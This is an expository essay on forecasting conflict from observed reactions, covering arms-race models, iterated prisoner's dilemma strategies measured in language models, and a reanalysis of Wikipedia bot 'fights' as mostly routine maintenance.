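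Even when researchers find a stable reaction, it may not last. *The econometrics of arms races* (Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou, 2000) lists this question of "structural stability" among the main issues in estimating such models. *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007) discusses the example of India and Pakistan, whose military spending from 1962 to 1997 gave more evidence than usual of a steady Richardson-type process. The relationship seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both countries went nuclear, so 35 years of data would not have prepared a forecaster for the period when a mistake would have mattered most.

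### Forecasting from hostile and friendly acts

Budgets are annual and record preparations, not hostile acts. Event data are closer to the log in the opening example because they list who did what to whom on which date, usually from news reports. Researchers often score how cooperative or hostile each act is on a scale developed by the political scientist Joshua Goldstein.

Goldstein and Freeman (1991), in *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations*, used data of this kind to ask whether great powers respond to each other or continue their own routines. They found a relatively stable mix of both in all three countries' behaviour. None of the three became more cooperative after hostile treatment. The Soviet Union and China also punished each other for cooperating with the United States, so data on the Soviet–Chinese pair alone would have omitted one cause of its hostility. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010),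 in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, review this and related research.

The reactions seem to have been weak. In later work on the United States and China, Goldstein found strong inertia, and each side returned less than it received. This suggests a loop gain below one, so the relationship would settle after a shock. Sheen Rajmaira and Michael Ward found no short-term reciprocity among the three powers. Each mostly followed its own past behaviour, and relations returned to a long-run level of conflict after crises. Although the two accounts differ on how the powers responded from month to month, both would lead a forecaster to expect most crises to fade.

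The breaks between stable periods are harder to predict. Goldstein and Freeman found steady patterns from the mid-1950s to the late 1960s and from the early 1970s to the early 1980s. According to Crescenzi and colleagues, the breakpoints coincide with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, and roughly with changes of leadership in Moscow and of the governing party in Washington. A forecast based on past reactions would have worked reasonably well within each period but could have failed between them. Goldstein and Freeman concluded that cooperation had passed a threshold and that the world would not return to major hostility, which is hard to reconcile with relations between Russia and the United States since 2022.

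States may also react differently depending on how their last crisis ended. Russell Leng, whose work the same review describes, found that leaders facing a rival of similar strength tend to repeat a strategy that succeeded and to adopt a more coercive one after a failure. To use this in a forecast, an observer has to know which outcomes a government counts as failures, and that depends on what it wanted.

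Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001), in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, studied twelve pairs of international actors and found that nearly all those in sustained conflict responded to each other in kind. Yet reciprocity did not predict whether conflict or cooperation would increase in the long run. This fits the equations, in which two states with a loop gain of 0.8 and two with a loop gain of 1.2 both reciprocate. A test that only detects a response would not distinguish the two pairs.

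Beckmann and colleagues applied the equations to the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, which lasted from May 1998 to May 2000. They chose this war because outside powers did not play a decisive part in it. They added up the daily scores of each country's acts towards the other, from about three years before the war to about three years after it. The running total represented the country's level of aggression, and the daily score represented the change in that level.

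Each side's acts helped to predict the other's before, during and after the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea, as Richardson's equations require. But the equations also require a state's own level of aggression to affect what it does next, because fatigue brings that level down, and Beckmann and colleagues found no sign of this effect in any of the three periods. Without it, nothing in the equations would make such a conflict subside. In this war, the final Ethiopian offensive cut Eritrea's lines of communication and prepared the way for a ceasefire.

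They take this as evidence against using the model for open war, where large operations come in bursts and the rainy season can halt motorised troops. They do not think it discredits the equations for arms races. The evidence also comes from only one war, and the scoring of events may measure aggression poorly.

The same data show why it is harder to predict the start of a war than its continuation. In the years before May 1998 the running totals stayed level, although the two countries were already reacting to each other. A forecast made in April 1998 by extending those totals would have been for more quiet, but the next month Eritrea attacked the town of Badme. Once the war had begun, one day's score was a better guide to the following week's scores, probably because military operations tend to last several days.

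The outbreak of war is also harder to predict because it is rare. Suppose war breaks out next month in one of every 1,000 peaceful pairs of rivals, and a forecasting method correctly predicts nine in ten outbreaks but raises a false alarm for one in twenty pairs that stay peaceful. For every 1,000 pairs, it will raise about 50 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms will be right. Predicting that an ongoing war will continue into the next month, by contrast, is usually correct.

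### Putting national goals back

Critics had long objected that the equations leave out what nations are trying to achieve. In *An Optimal Control Model of Arms Races*, Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues (1977) tried to fix this with optimal control theory, the mathematics of finding the best way to steer a system over time. One nation, the controller, chooses its level of arms, and the other reacts as in Richardson's model. The controller aims for an "arms balance", a concept they took from the literature on the balance of power. The penalty for missing it is quadratic, so doubling the error quadruples the penalty. They derived the controller's best policy and estimated its parameters from military spending between 1947 and 1972, with shorter series for some of the parties.

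Gillespie and colleagues found that Israel's policy led to equilibrium and stability, but the policy of its Arab opponents (Egypt, Syria and Jordan) did not. Richardson's condition, ab > kl, can't distinguish between the two sides of a race because it is a property of the pair. In Gillespie and colleagues' analysis, the United States and the Soviet Union followed unstable strategies when treated as separate countries but stable ones when treated as parts of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. A forecast of the Cold War arms race would therefore have depended on whether the forecaster treated the parties as countries or alliances.

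The model's main gain is that it links a goal to a reaction. If an analyst believes that a government is about to change its goal, the model can show how its spending should change, before any new budget appears. A small example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that each of two governments wants 1.2 times its rival's arms plus a fixed margin m, but dislikes the cost. Each chooses its own arms x, given the rival's y, to make this as small as possible:

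(1.2y + m − x)² + cx²

The weight on cost is c, and the best choice is x = (1.2y + m)/(1 + c). With c = 0.25, the reaction strength is 1.2/1.25 = 0.96, the loop gain is about 0.92, and arms levels settle. If a new government in one country halves its c to 0.125, its reaction strength rises to about 1.07, the loop gain becomes 1.02, and arms grow without limit. An analyst who knew the governments' goals and had heard the election promises could have predicted this, but an observer with only the old budgets would have kept forecasting that arms levels would settle.

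No one could have inferred the goal from those old budgets, either. A government that ignores cost and wants only 0.96 times its rival's arms plus 0.8 times the same margin would have reacted in exactly the same way, but halving its c would have changed nothing.

To get their link, Gillespie and colleagues had to take the objective as given, without observing it independently. They also had to let only one nation optimise at a time while the other reacted by rule, and to assume that the controller could in principle choose any level of arms. Two years later, largely the same group published *Deterrence and arms races*, in which the goal was to be able to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. Both goals are reasonable, but a forecaster who uses either one is guessing at objectives, and if the guess is wrong, the forecast may be worse than one from Richardson's original equations.

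Richardson's work suggests that under certain conditions one side could start mutual disarmament by cutting its own arms. Crescenzi and colleagues describe an argument by George Downs, David Rocke and Randolph Siverson that this fails if both sides would rather arm than see both disarm, perhaps because of domestic pressure for military spending. Records from years when neither side offered a cut would not show whether the rivals had such preferences.

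Adding goals to Richardson's model does not always change the form of its equations. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* treats an arms race as a game in which each state plans the best reply to the other's strategy. If the costs are quadratic, the result has the same structure as Richardson's model. Governments that calculate carefully can therefore produce the pattern he attributed to people who don't stop to think. As long as the governments' goals and costs stay the same, an observer can forecast their arms without knowing whether they calculate.

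That equivalence may not hold when states try to anticipate each other. In *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, Brito and Intriligator (1974) model two countries that each divide their income between consumption and weapons. If both countries are short-sighted, their arms settle at a stable level, as they can in Richardson's equations. If each instead uses the other's current arms and rate of growth to predict its future arms, and plans its own investment accordingly, stability is no longer certain.

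## Retaliation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

States set their arms budgets once a year, and those budgets may respond to many things besides a rival. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players face the same simple choice every round and have only each other to respond to, so an observer can measure their reactions much more closely.

In each round, both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual scores, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player always scores more in a single round by defecting, yet two defectors do worse than two cooperators. Because the game repeats, a player can retaliate for a defection in the next round. Defection is the only hostile act and can't become more severe, so escalation here means that defections become more frequent.

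### Two probabilities for each player

The simplest retaliating player responds only to the other player's last move. After its opening move, it cooperates with probability p if the other just cooperated and with probability q if the other just defected. Game theorists call this a reactive strategy. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other's last move, has p = 1 and q = 0. A player that always defects has p = q = 0. The reaction strength, r = p − q, measures how much a defection by one player lowers the other's chance of cooperating next.

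Suppose that two players have the same p and q, and let c be the share of rounds in which each cooperates in the long run. In a share c of rounds, a player has just seen the other cooperate, and it cooperates with probability p. In the remaining share, 1 − c, it has just seen a defection, and it cooperates with probability q. So

c = pc + q(1 − c)

and solving for c gives

c = q / (1 − (p − q))

The scores don't appear in this formula, so an observer who knew p and q could make the forecast without knowing whether the players wanted points or revenge.

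Suppose two tit-for-tat players each make a mistake 1% of the time, so that p = 0.99 and q = 0.01. Then c = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A mistaken defection provokes a retaliation, which provokes another, until a further mistake interrupts the cycle. If the players instead forgive one defection in three, so that q = 1/3, then c = 0.333/0.343, or about 0.97.

If the two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, they approach their long-run cooperation rate of 0.5 slowly, because the gap shrinks by only 2% per round. They still cooperate about 91% of the time after ten rounds, and the rate takes about 34 rounds to fall to 75%. Someone who watched only the opening rounds would think they were almost as cooperative as the forgiving pair.

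For two different players, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, use the same reasoning. If x₁ and x₂ are the players' long-run rates of cooperation, then

x₁ = q₁ + r₁x₂

x₂ = q₂ + r₂x₁

and therefore

x₁ = (q₁ + r₁q₂) / (1 − r₁r₂)

The product r₁r₂ is the loop gain. A player's reaction strength can't exceed one here, so the loop gain can't either, and a conflict can't grow without limit. A disturbance shrinks by the factor r₁r₂ every two rounds, so the loop gain determines how long it lasts. When the tit-for-tat player with 1% errors meets the forgiving player, the loop gain is 0.64, and they cooperate 94% and 95% of the time, respectively. An observer who had seen the tit-for-tat player only against a copy of itself would have expected it to defect far more.

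### Players who remember their own last move

A reactive player ignores what it did itself. A memory-one player takes both last moves into account, so it needs four probabilities: its chance of cooperating after both cooperated, after the other exploited it, after it exploited the other, and after both defected. (To exploit means to defect while the other cooperates.)

The two players' last moves put the game in one of four states. In each state, multiplying the players' probabilities of making each move gives the chance of each possible next state. For example, if one player cooperates with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, the chance that both cooperate is 0.0099. A process whose next state depends only on the present one is called a Markov chain. In the long run, each state's share of rounds must equal the sum of all four states' shares, each multiplied by the chance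 of moving from that state to this one. Solving these linear equations gives each player's rate of cooperation, again without using the scores.

Win-stay, lose-shift is a memory-one strategy that repeats its last move if that move earned 3 or 5 points and switches if it earned 0 or 1. With 1% errors, its four probabilities of cooperating are 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.99. When two such players meet and one defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then both return to cooperating. In the long run, they cooperate 97% of the time.

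An observer who recorded only p and q from that match would find p = 0.98 and q = 0.66, and the formula for reactive players would correctly give a cooperation rate of 97%. If one of the players then met someone who always cooperates, the observer would forecast that the player cooperates 98% of the time, but the true long-run rate would be 50%. After its first mistaken defection, the player earns 5 points, counts that as a win and keeps defecting until another mistake makes it stop. Values of p and q that fit one match can therefore give a badly wrong forecast when the player meets a new opponent, even though the player's rule has not changed.

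### One player's hold over both scores

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that a memory-one player can impose a fixed linear relation on the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

The easiest case to check uses a simpler set of scores. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other 2. Player 1's average score is then 2x₂ − x₁. If player 2 is reactive, x₂ equals q₂ + r₂x₁, so player 1's score is

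2q₂ + (2r₂ − 1)x₁

If player 2's reaction strength is exactly one half, the last term disappears. Player 1 then averages 2q₂ points per round whether it cooperates always, never or at random. Game theorists call strategies that fix the opponent's score in this way equalizers.

Press and Dyson also described extortion. With the usual scores, a player can make its own gain above 1 point (the score for mutual defection) three times as large as the other's. To see how, count a cooperation as 1 and a defection as 0. A player's moves must stay between those two values, so over a long game its average change from one move to the next is zero. The extortionate player chooses its probabilities so that its expected change after each outcome is 1/26 of this quantity:

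(own score − 1) − 3 × (other's score − 1)

| Last round | Quantity | Expected change | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| The other exploited it | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| It exploited the other | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The changes average zero, so the quantity must too, which makes the player's gain three times the other's. If the other always cooperates, the extortionate player averages 3.73 points and the other 1.91. If the other always defects, both average 1. Press and Dyson showed that a longer memory doesn't help the other player change this ratio, because any strategy it uses against a memory-one opponent earns the same scores as some memory-one strategy.

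An observer who knows only how the extortionate player reacts can therefore predict how the two scores will be related. But this relation does not determine how much the two players will cooperate. Knowing the opponent's objective would let the observer predict that too, because an opponent that wants as many points as possible should give in and cooperate, while one that mainly wants not to fall behind should defect.

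### What researchers have measured in language models

Researchers can measure these probabilities in language models by having them play many rounds. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments and collected nearly 32,000 moves. Most tournaments mixed models from OpenAI and Google with ten classic programs, such as tit-for-tat. The last one contained three language models, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. Each prompt included the scores, the match history, the chance that the match would end after each round (10% in the last tournament), and an instruction to maximise the model's total score.

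| Model | After both cooperated | After the other exploited it | After it exploited the other | After both defected | Observed cooperation | Two copies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 | 95.8% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 95.7% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 92.5% | 62% |

The first five columns of figures come from the last tournament, and the final column is calculated from the four-state chain, assuming the probabilities stay fixed. The observed cooperation rates differ by only about three percentage points, but the reaction probabilities imply very different long-run rates. Two copies of Gemini that began by cooperating would average about 95% cooperation over their first ten rounds, roughly the length of these matches. Gemini's low probability of forgiving a defection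 would noticeably reduce cooperation only in longer matches, where there would be more accidental or exploratory defections.

These figures come from single runs of each tournament with small models that are now old. Still, they show that models with the same stated objective can react quite differently, as the pricing models did. When the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, Gemini cooperated in 85.2% of moves and GPT-4o mini in 87.6%. When Payne and Alloui-Cros raised that chance to 75% in an otherwise similar tournament, the rates were 2.2% and 95.7%. A forecaster who knew that both models had the goal of scoring points and that matches would be very short would have predicted defection, which was correct for Gemini but wrong for GPT-4o mini.

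In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told a model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, rather than waiting for each situation to arise in play. They asked 50 times for each of the four possible outcomes and 50 times for the opening round. The prompt called the two options L and R and avoided the game's usual terms.

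| Model | After both cooperated | After the other exploited it | After it exploited the other | After both defected | Two copies in the long run, with 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 96% |

The fifth model, GPT-5, played a strategy between Claude's and win-stay, lose-shift. The last column assumes that each player does the opposite of what it intended in 1% of rounds. Without errors, two copies of any of these models that began by cooperating would keep cooperating forever.

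When Pal and colleagues had the five models play each other and told them that a game would last at least ten rounds, all five cooperated throughout. A log of those games would not show how GPT-4o or Llama would react to a defection, just as constant prices hid the pricing programs' punishments. Yet a single mistake would start lasting hostilities between two copies of GPT-4o, while two copies of Llama would usually recover within a few rounds. An observer can find this difference by asking the models directly about every situation, without knowing their objectives.

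A model may not react in a real match as it does to one isolated question. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran 10,000 ten-round games in which five models each played a copy of themselves. In all five, the model's own last move influenced its next move more than the partner's last move did. A cooperative move by the partner made Qwen3 less likely to cooperate. Describing each player only by how likely it is to cooperate after its partner cooperates or defects would leave out the larger influence, the player's own last move.

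Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four textbook strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. Most sequences matched none of them exactly. When they assigned each sequence to the nearest strategy, about 95% of those labelled tit-for-tat departed from it at least once. Ten rounds are too few to identify a player's rule with much confidence.

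### Longer memories and identical players

The four-state chain assumes that only the last round matters, but Payne and Alloui-Cros's results suggest that this isn't true for language models. After an opponent exploited it, GPT-4o mini cooperated again 15.5% of the time in the tournament with the classic programs and 47.3% of the time in the one made up mostly of language models. The chance of the match ending was 10% in both. If the last round had determined the model's behaviour, the two cooperation rates should have been close.

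Pal and colleagues directly tested whether the models' choices depended on the previous two rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, four of the five models cooperated regardless of what had happened in the round before it. Claude defected if the other player had exploited it in that earlier round, so the four probabilities measured in the first experiment would not have shown this delayed retaliation.

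Measuring longer memories quickly becomes impractical. As *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) sets out, a strategy that remembers n rounds needs 4ⁿ probabilities, which is 16 for two rounds and more than a million for ten. The effect of a longer memory is also hard to guess in advance. *The Memory Curse* (2026) links longer recall to a loss of cooperative intent in language models, but one of its own examples goes the other way. With the last 80 rounds in view, Llama 4 Scout noted that both players had always cooperated and chose to continue. (The game was the traveler's dilemma, which has a similar conflict between individual and joint gain.)

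An observer can get round this problem if an agent fixes its strategy in advance. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models describe strategies for group games and then translate them into computer programs. The researchers ran each program through every sequence of cooperation levels it could meet from three other players over seven rounds, a total of 5,461 situations. This gives an observer the program's reaction function for those seven rounds, including reactions that ordinary play might never reveal. But the method requires access to the program, and most agents don't commit to one.

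The chain also assumes that the two players make their random choices independently, which may be false for copies of one model. The agents that all defected together in Anthropic's game could communicate and had settled on one strategy. Anthropic gives no figures for this game. As an illustration, if each player errs in 1% of rounds, two independent players will both err in the same round once in 10,000 rounds, while two players whose errors always coincide will do so once in 100. If both play tit-for-tat, each cooperates half the time in either case, but they spend half their rounds in mutual defection if their errors coincide and a quarter if their errors are independent.

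Cooperation can also depend on what a model believes about its partner. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that cooperation depended on whether a model inferred that the other's choices were correlated with its own. Models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs as with a copy of themselves. A record of moves won't contain that inference, particularly if the model draws it from something it read before the first round.

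### Players who learn during the game

Wolfe and Plotkin simulated players who adjust p and q during play instead of keeping them fixed as above. Each player moves its own p and q a little in the direction that most rapidly raises its average score against everyone else. Suppose a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gives the other player 2. If it cooperates slightly more often, it loses some points directly and gains back 2r₂ times as many through its partner's response, where r₂ is the partner's reaction strength. A learner therefore becomes more cooperative if r₂ is above one half and less cooperative if it is below.

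The threshold of one half is the ratio of cost to benefit. The payoffs did not affect the long-run rate when p and q were fixed, but they determine whether learning players become more or less cooperative. If partners have a reaction strength of 0.6, a learner will become more cooperative when the ratio is 0.5 and less cooperative when it is 0.7. To tell these cases apart from the same log, an observer would need to know the payoffs and that the players care about them.

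A forecaster may also need to know how much the agents' learning speeds vary. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random starting strategies and a cost-to-benefit ratio of one half. When everyone learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting. When learning speeds varied, it reached a generous form of tit-for-tat, with p close to 1 and q close to one half, and nearly everyone cooperated. In both cases the players first stopped forgiving defections. In the population with varied speeds, the slow learners still rewarded cooperation strongly at that point, so the others did better by cooperating again. Both populations had the same payoffs and objective, so knowing those would not have been enough to predict the outcome. The players in this model can calculate exactly which small change would help them most, and real agents may learn less precisely.

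### A known last round

Neither player can retaliate after the last round, so if both know when it is and care only about points, both should defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter defection in the round before, and the same argument works backwards to the first round. Game theory therefore predicts that both will defect in every round.

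Language models follow this argument only partly, and to varying degrees. When Pal and colleagues announced that a game would last exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 defected in the last round and the other four models never did. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 kinds of game. In the ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than 54% of the time through round nine, and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds.

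Gemini's change wasn't a reaction to anything the other player did, so no reaction probability from the first nine rounds would have predicted it. A forecaster who knew the number of rounds and that Gemini's objective was to score points could have predicted the change. By the same reasoning, the forecaster would have predicted Claude's final move incorrectly in most games.

When models don't know how long a game will last, they may keep cooperating. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15 in games where the prompts did not tell the models the length. The models could also send each other messages, which may have helped them cooperate. An observer should put less trust in a long record of cooperation between two agents if the observer knows they have a deadline.

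### When the prompt changes the probabilities

A model's reactions can change with details that would not affect a rational player. Pal and colleagues first told models only that the interaction would last several rounds, then replaced this with a sentence stating the chance that the game would end after each round. Even when that chance was only 1%, Llama stopped forgiving defections altogether and played the same strategy as GPT-4o in the table above. With a 1% error rate, the long-run forecast for two copies of Llama would drop from 96% cooperation to 1.5%.

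Han and colleagues multiplied all the game's penalties by constants ranging from 0.01 to 1,000. This is equivalent to changing the currency and should have no effect on a player who cares only about the penalties. But Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied from 27% to 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied only from 37% to 45%. The size of the effect also depended on the language of the prompt, although the Arabic and Chinese versions differed slightly in wording too.

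Changing the model can also change how often an agent cooperates. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. Even careful measurements of an agent's reactions could therefore lose most of their predictive value when its owner switches to a newer model.

Sometimes a forecast is worse because the observer doesn't know the agents' objective. Pal and colleagues added single sentences to their prompt. When the added sentence told the models to exploit the other agent as much as possible, all five switched to defection in almost every situation. An observer who saw that sentence would have made a much better forecast than one who had only the earlier reaction probabilities. When the sentence was "Maximize your own number of points", Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini almost always defected, but GPT-5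 and Llama kept strategies that could sustain cooperation.

Telling an agent that it is cooperative can even make it cooperate less than telling it that it is selfish. Han and colleagues gave each agent one of these two descriptions. At payoff scales of 0.25 and above, Claude and Gemini cooperated about 20 percentage points more when told that they were cooperative than when told that they were selfish, but Qwen3 cooperated 68 points less. Han and colleagues could not establish why. They didn't test whether the models understood the dilemma, so Qwen3 may have misread which option was the cooperative one. Whatever the reason, an observer who had read Qwen3's private instruction would have predicted the opposite of what it did, and one who had measured its moves under the same prompt would have avoided that mistake.

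## Wikipedia's editing bots and the misreading of reversals as fights

The rules of the prisoner's dilemma define which move is hostile, but logs of real agents rarely identify hostile acts. An observer therefore has to decide which acts count as hostile before measuring how the agents react to them. Two teams that studied Wikipedia's bots made this decision differently and reached nearly opposite conclusions about how often the bots fight.

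A Wikipedia bot is a program that does repetitive chores, such as checking spelling, undoing vandalism or updating links. Volunteers write the bots and run them from separate accounts. On English Wikipedia, a committee must approve each bot's task before the bot may edit articles. Bots made about 15% of all edits across the language editions in 2014.

### Counting reverts

In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) examined all edits in 13 language editions of Wikipedia over roughly its first ten years. They found 1,549 bots and traced each one to its owner. They measured disagreement by reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of an article. To detect reverts, they computed a hash of every version, a short code that is in practice unique to a given text. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had undone everything in between. They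 recorded this as the editor who restored the old version reverting the editor who had first changed it.

Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The figure for bots was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia.

Most of these differences come from how much the bots edit, as Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge. According to the tables in their 2016 preprint, English bots reverted another bot about twice per 1,000 edits, while people reverted each other 79 times per 1,000. Portuguese bots did so 6 times per 1,000 edits and German bots 4 times, so adjusting for the number of edits removes most of the nearly eightfold gap between them.

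Reciprocity seemed better evidence of fighting. In 46% of the pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, each had reverted the other, compared with 9% of human pairs. Bots also reverted each other more slowly than humans did, typically about a month apart, and an exchange could last for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues gave each pair a running score that rose by one when the first editor reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. They then sorted the pairs with more than five reverts by how quickly and how evenly the reverts went back and forth. About 52% of English bot pairs and 77% of Czech ones fell into the two more balanced groups. Since exchanges were more balanced in smaller editions, the researchers suggested that conflict was more likely where there were fewer bots.

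A reaction-only forecast from these figures would probably predict a long, steady feud, with each bot responding to the other about once a month. The press described the bots similarly. A news story reposted by Columbia Engineering called the conflict between Xqbot and Darknessbot one of the most intense battles, saying that Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of Darknessbot's edits and Darknessbot "retaliated" more than 1,700 times. But according to the same story, they clashed over 3,629 articles, or about one revert per article, so if they were fighting over what the articles should contain, nearly every fight ended after a single revert.

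### What the bots were doing

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the count for seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They found 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. In 94% of cases, the revert was the only one between those two bots on that article. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days.

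They then read page histories, requests for approval and discussions among bot owners to learn what the bots were for. They sorted the reverts using more than 60 patterns in the edit summaries, the short notes in which bots describe each edit, and checked the sorting by inspecting random samples of the edits themselves. The table groups some of their categories.

| What the reverting bot was doing | English | Spanish | German |
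|---|---|---|---|
| Updating links between language editions | 49.4% | 79.1% | 95.5% |
| Correcting redirects | 45.2% | 14.0% | 1.8% |
| Updating categories and page notices | 2.4% | 0.4% | under 0.1% |
| Other routine work | 0.2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Unclear, but the summary mentions a revert | 0.4% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| Taking part in an identified fight | 1.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Not classified | 1.1% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

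Counting every revert in the last three rows as part of a fight gives a total of 3.5% across all seven editions, so Geiger and Halfaker put the share of real conflict at no more than 4%. Their stricter estimate, about 0.5%, leaves out any revert that came more than 180 days after the original edit or was the only one between those two bots on that page.

Both researchers had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that hosts it, so they knew how to interpret its logs but may also have been inclined to think well of its bots. They published their data and code, so others can check the classification. Their data also include the years after 2010, when bots removed language links in bulk, which probably raised the share of routine work. Still, Tsvetkova and colleagues had already found that most of the disagreement was between bots specialising in links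 between languages.

### One article, three titles

Xqbot and DarknessBot (Geiger and Halfaker's spelling) both correct double redirects. A redirect is a page that sends readers to an article with a different title. When someone renames an article, its old title becomes a redirect, so any earlier redirect to that title now leads to a second redirect instead of the article. If page A points to B and B points to C, both bots change A to point to C.

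The article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen in its title. Three people renamed it in turn, partly because Wikipedia's style guide on dashes kept changing. The last column shows the text of the page at the original title.

| Date | New title of the article | Who edited the hyphenated page | Where that page then pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Dash without spaces | The person renaming the article | Dash without spaces |
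| February 2009 | Dash with spaces | Xqbot, less than five hours later | Dash with spaces |
| September 2009 | Dash without spaces | DarknessBot | Dash without spaces |

After DarknessBot's edit, the page contained the same text as before Xqbot's edit. The two hashes match, so the method counts DarknessBot's edit as a revert of Xqbot's. Another 24 pages needed the same kind of correction, so one person's decision about a dash produced 25 apparently hostile reverts within a few minutes.

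Each bot was responding to a person renaming the article, and its rule did not refer to the other bot's edits. The reaction strength between them was therefore zero, although it would look substantial in a log of reverts. When two busy bots do the same chore for years, each will happen to correct some pages that the other edited last. Counting each pair's reverts across all articles will record these coincidences as reciprocity. This probably happens more where only a few bots do the work, which could help explain the result for smaller editions.

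The two interpretations also lead to different forecasts. If this was a feud, shutting down DarknessBot should have ended it, but if it was maintenance, Xqbot or another bot with the same code would have made the next correction. If people had stopped renaming the article, the bots would have had nothing more to correct on the page.

### Coding an act before forecasting the next one

An error in deciding which actions are hostile distorts the estimate of reaction strength before any forecasting begins. More data would not have fixed this, because another ten years of reverts would only have given a more precise estimate of a reaction that did not exist. A finer severity scale, like the escalation ladders, would not have helped either, because the observer would still have placed routine corrections on it.

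Knowing the bots' objectives would have helped here only if the researchers had used them to question how they coded the reversals. In *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), Taha Yasseri, a co-author of the study, said that the bots all worked to improve the encyclopedia, so their "rather antagonistic interactions" came as a surprise. That surprise was a reason to check whether the interactions were antagonistic at all.

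The original team has since changed its position somewhat. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), co-written by Yasseri and Tsvetkova, accepts that reverts between bots rarely indicate direct conflict and are mostly routine maintenance or the result of disputes between owners. But Yasseri's *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) still treats reverts as a straightforward way to identify negative interactions between editors, and says that bots can contribute to persistent conflicts with other machines.

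The opposite problem can also occur, where bots have compatible objectives but really do fight. In July 2016, CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies to references with dead links, and AnomieBOT was supposed to repair broken references. Because of a bug, CyberBot II instead deleted part of each reference, AnomieBOT restored it, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 times in four days on a single article. Throughout, CyberBot II described its edits as "rescuing" sources in its edit summaries, so an observer who relied on its stated purpose would have coded the deletions as helpful.

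RussBot and Cydebot reversed each other's edits because an administrator had updated the instructions for only one of them. Wikipedia's editors had decided to use the longer name for a category of Super Nintendo games. The administrator told Cydebot to move the pages to the category with that name but left an old redirect in place, which RussBot treated as an instruction to move them back. Both bots were meant to carry out the community's decisions. An observer would have needed to know each bot's exact inputs, as well as its general purpose, to predict the conflict.

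### Can behaviour replace purpose?

A defender of reaction-only forecasts could reply that an observer can code an act without knowing its purpose, by recording how much damage it does, how many resources the exchange uses, and whether such acts are becoming more frequent. The Wikipedia data allow at least a rough test of this reply.

Geiger and Halfaker filtered for speed and persistence by selecting reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the page. This raised the share of possible conflicts from 3.5% to about 10% (3,007 of 30,642 reverts), but the rest were still routine.

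It also missed many real fights. Geiger and Halfaker identified fights on English Wikipedia that account for about 3,400 reverts, but only 1,722 of those reverts met both conditions. One reason may be that repairing a malfunctioning bot's work sometimes takes only one revert per page. These fights alone make up about 0.6% of all the article reverts they studied, so their 0.5% estimate of real conflict is probably slightly too low.

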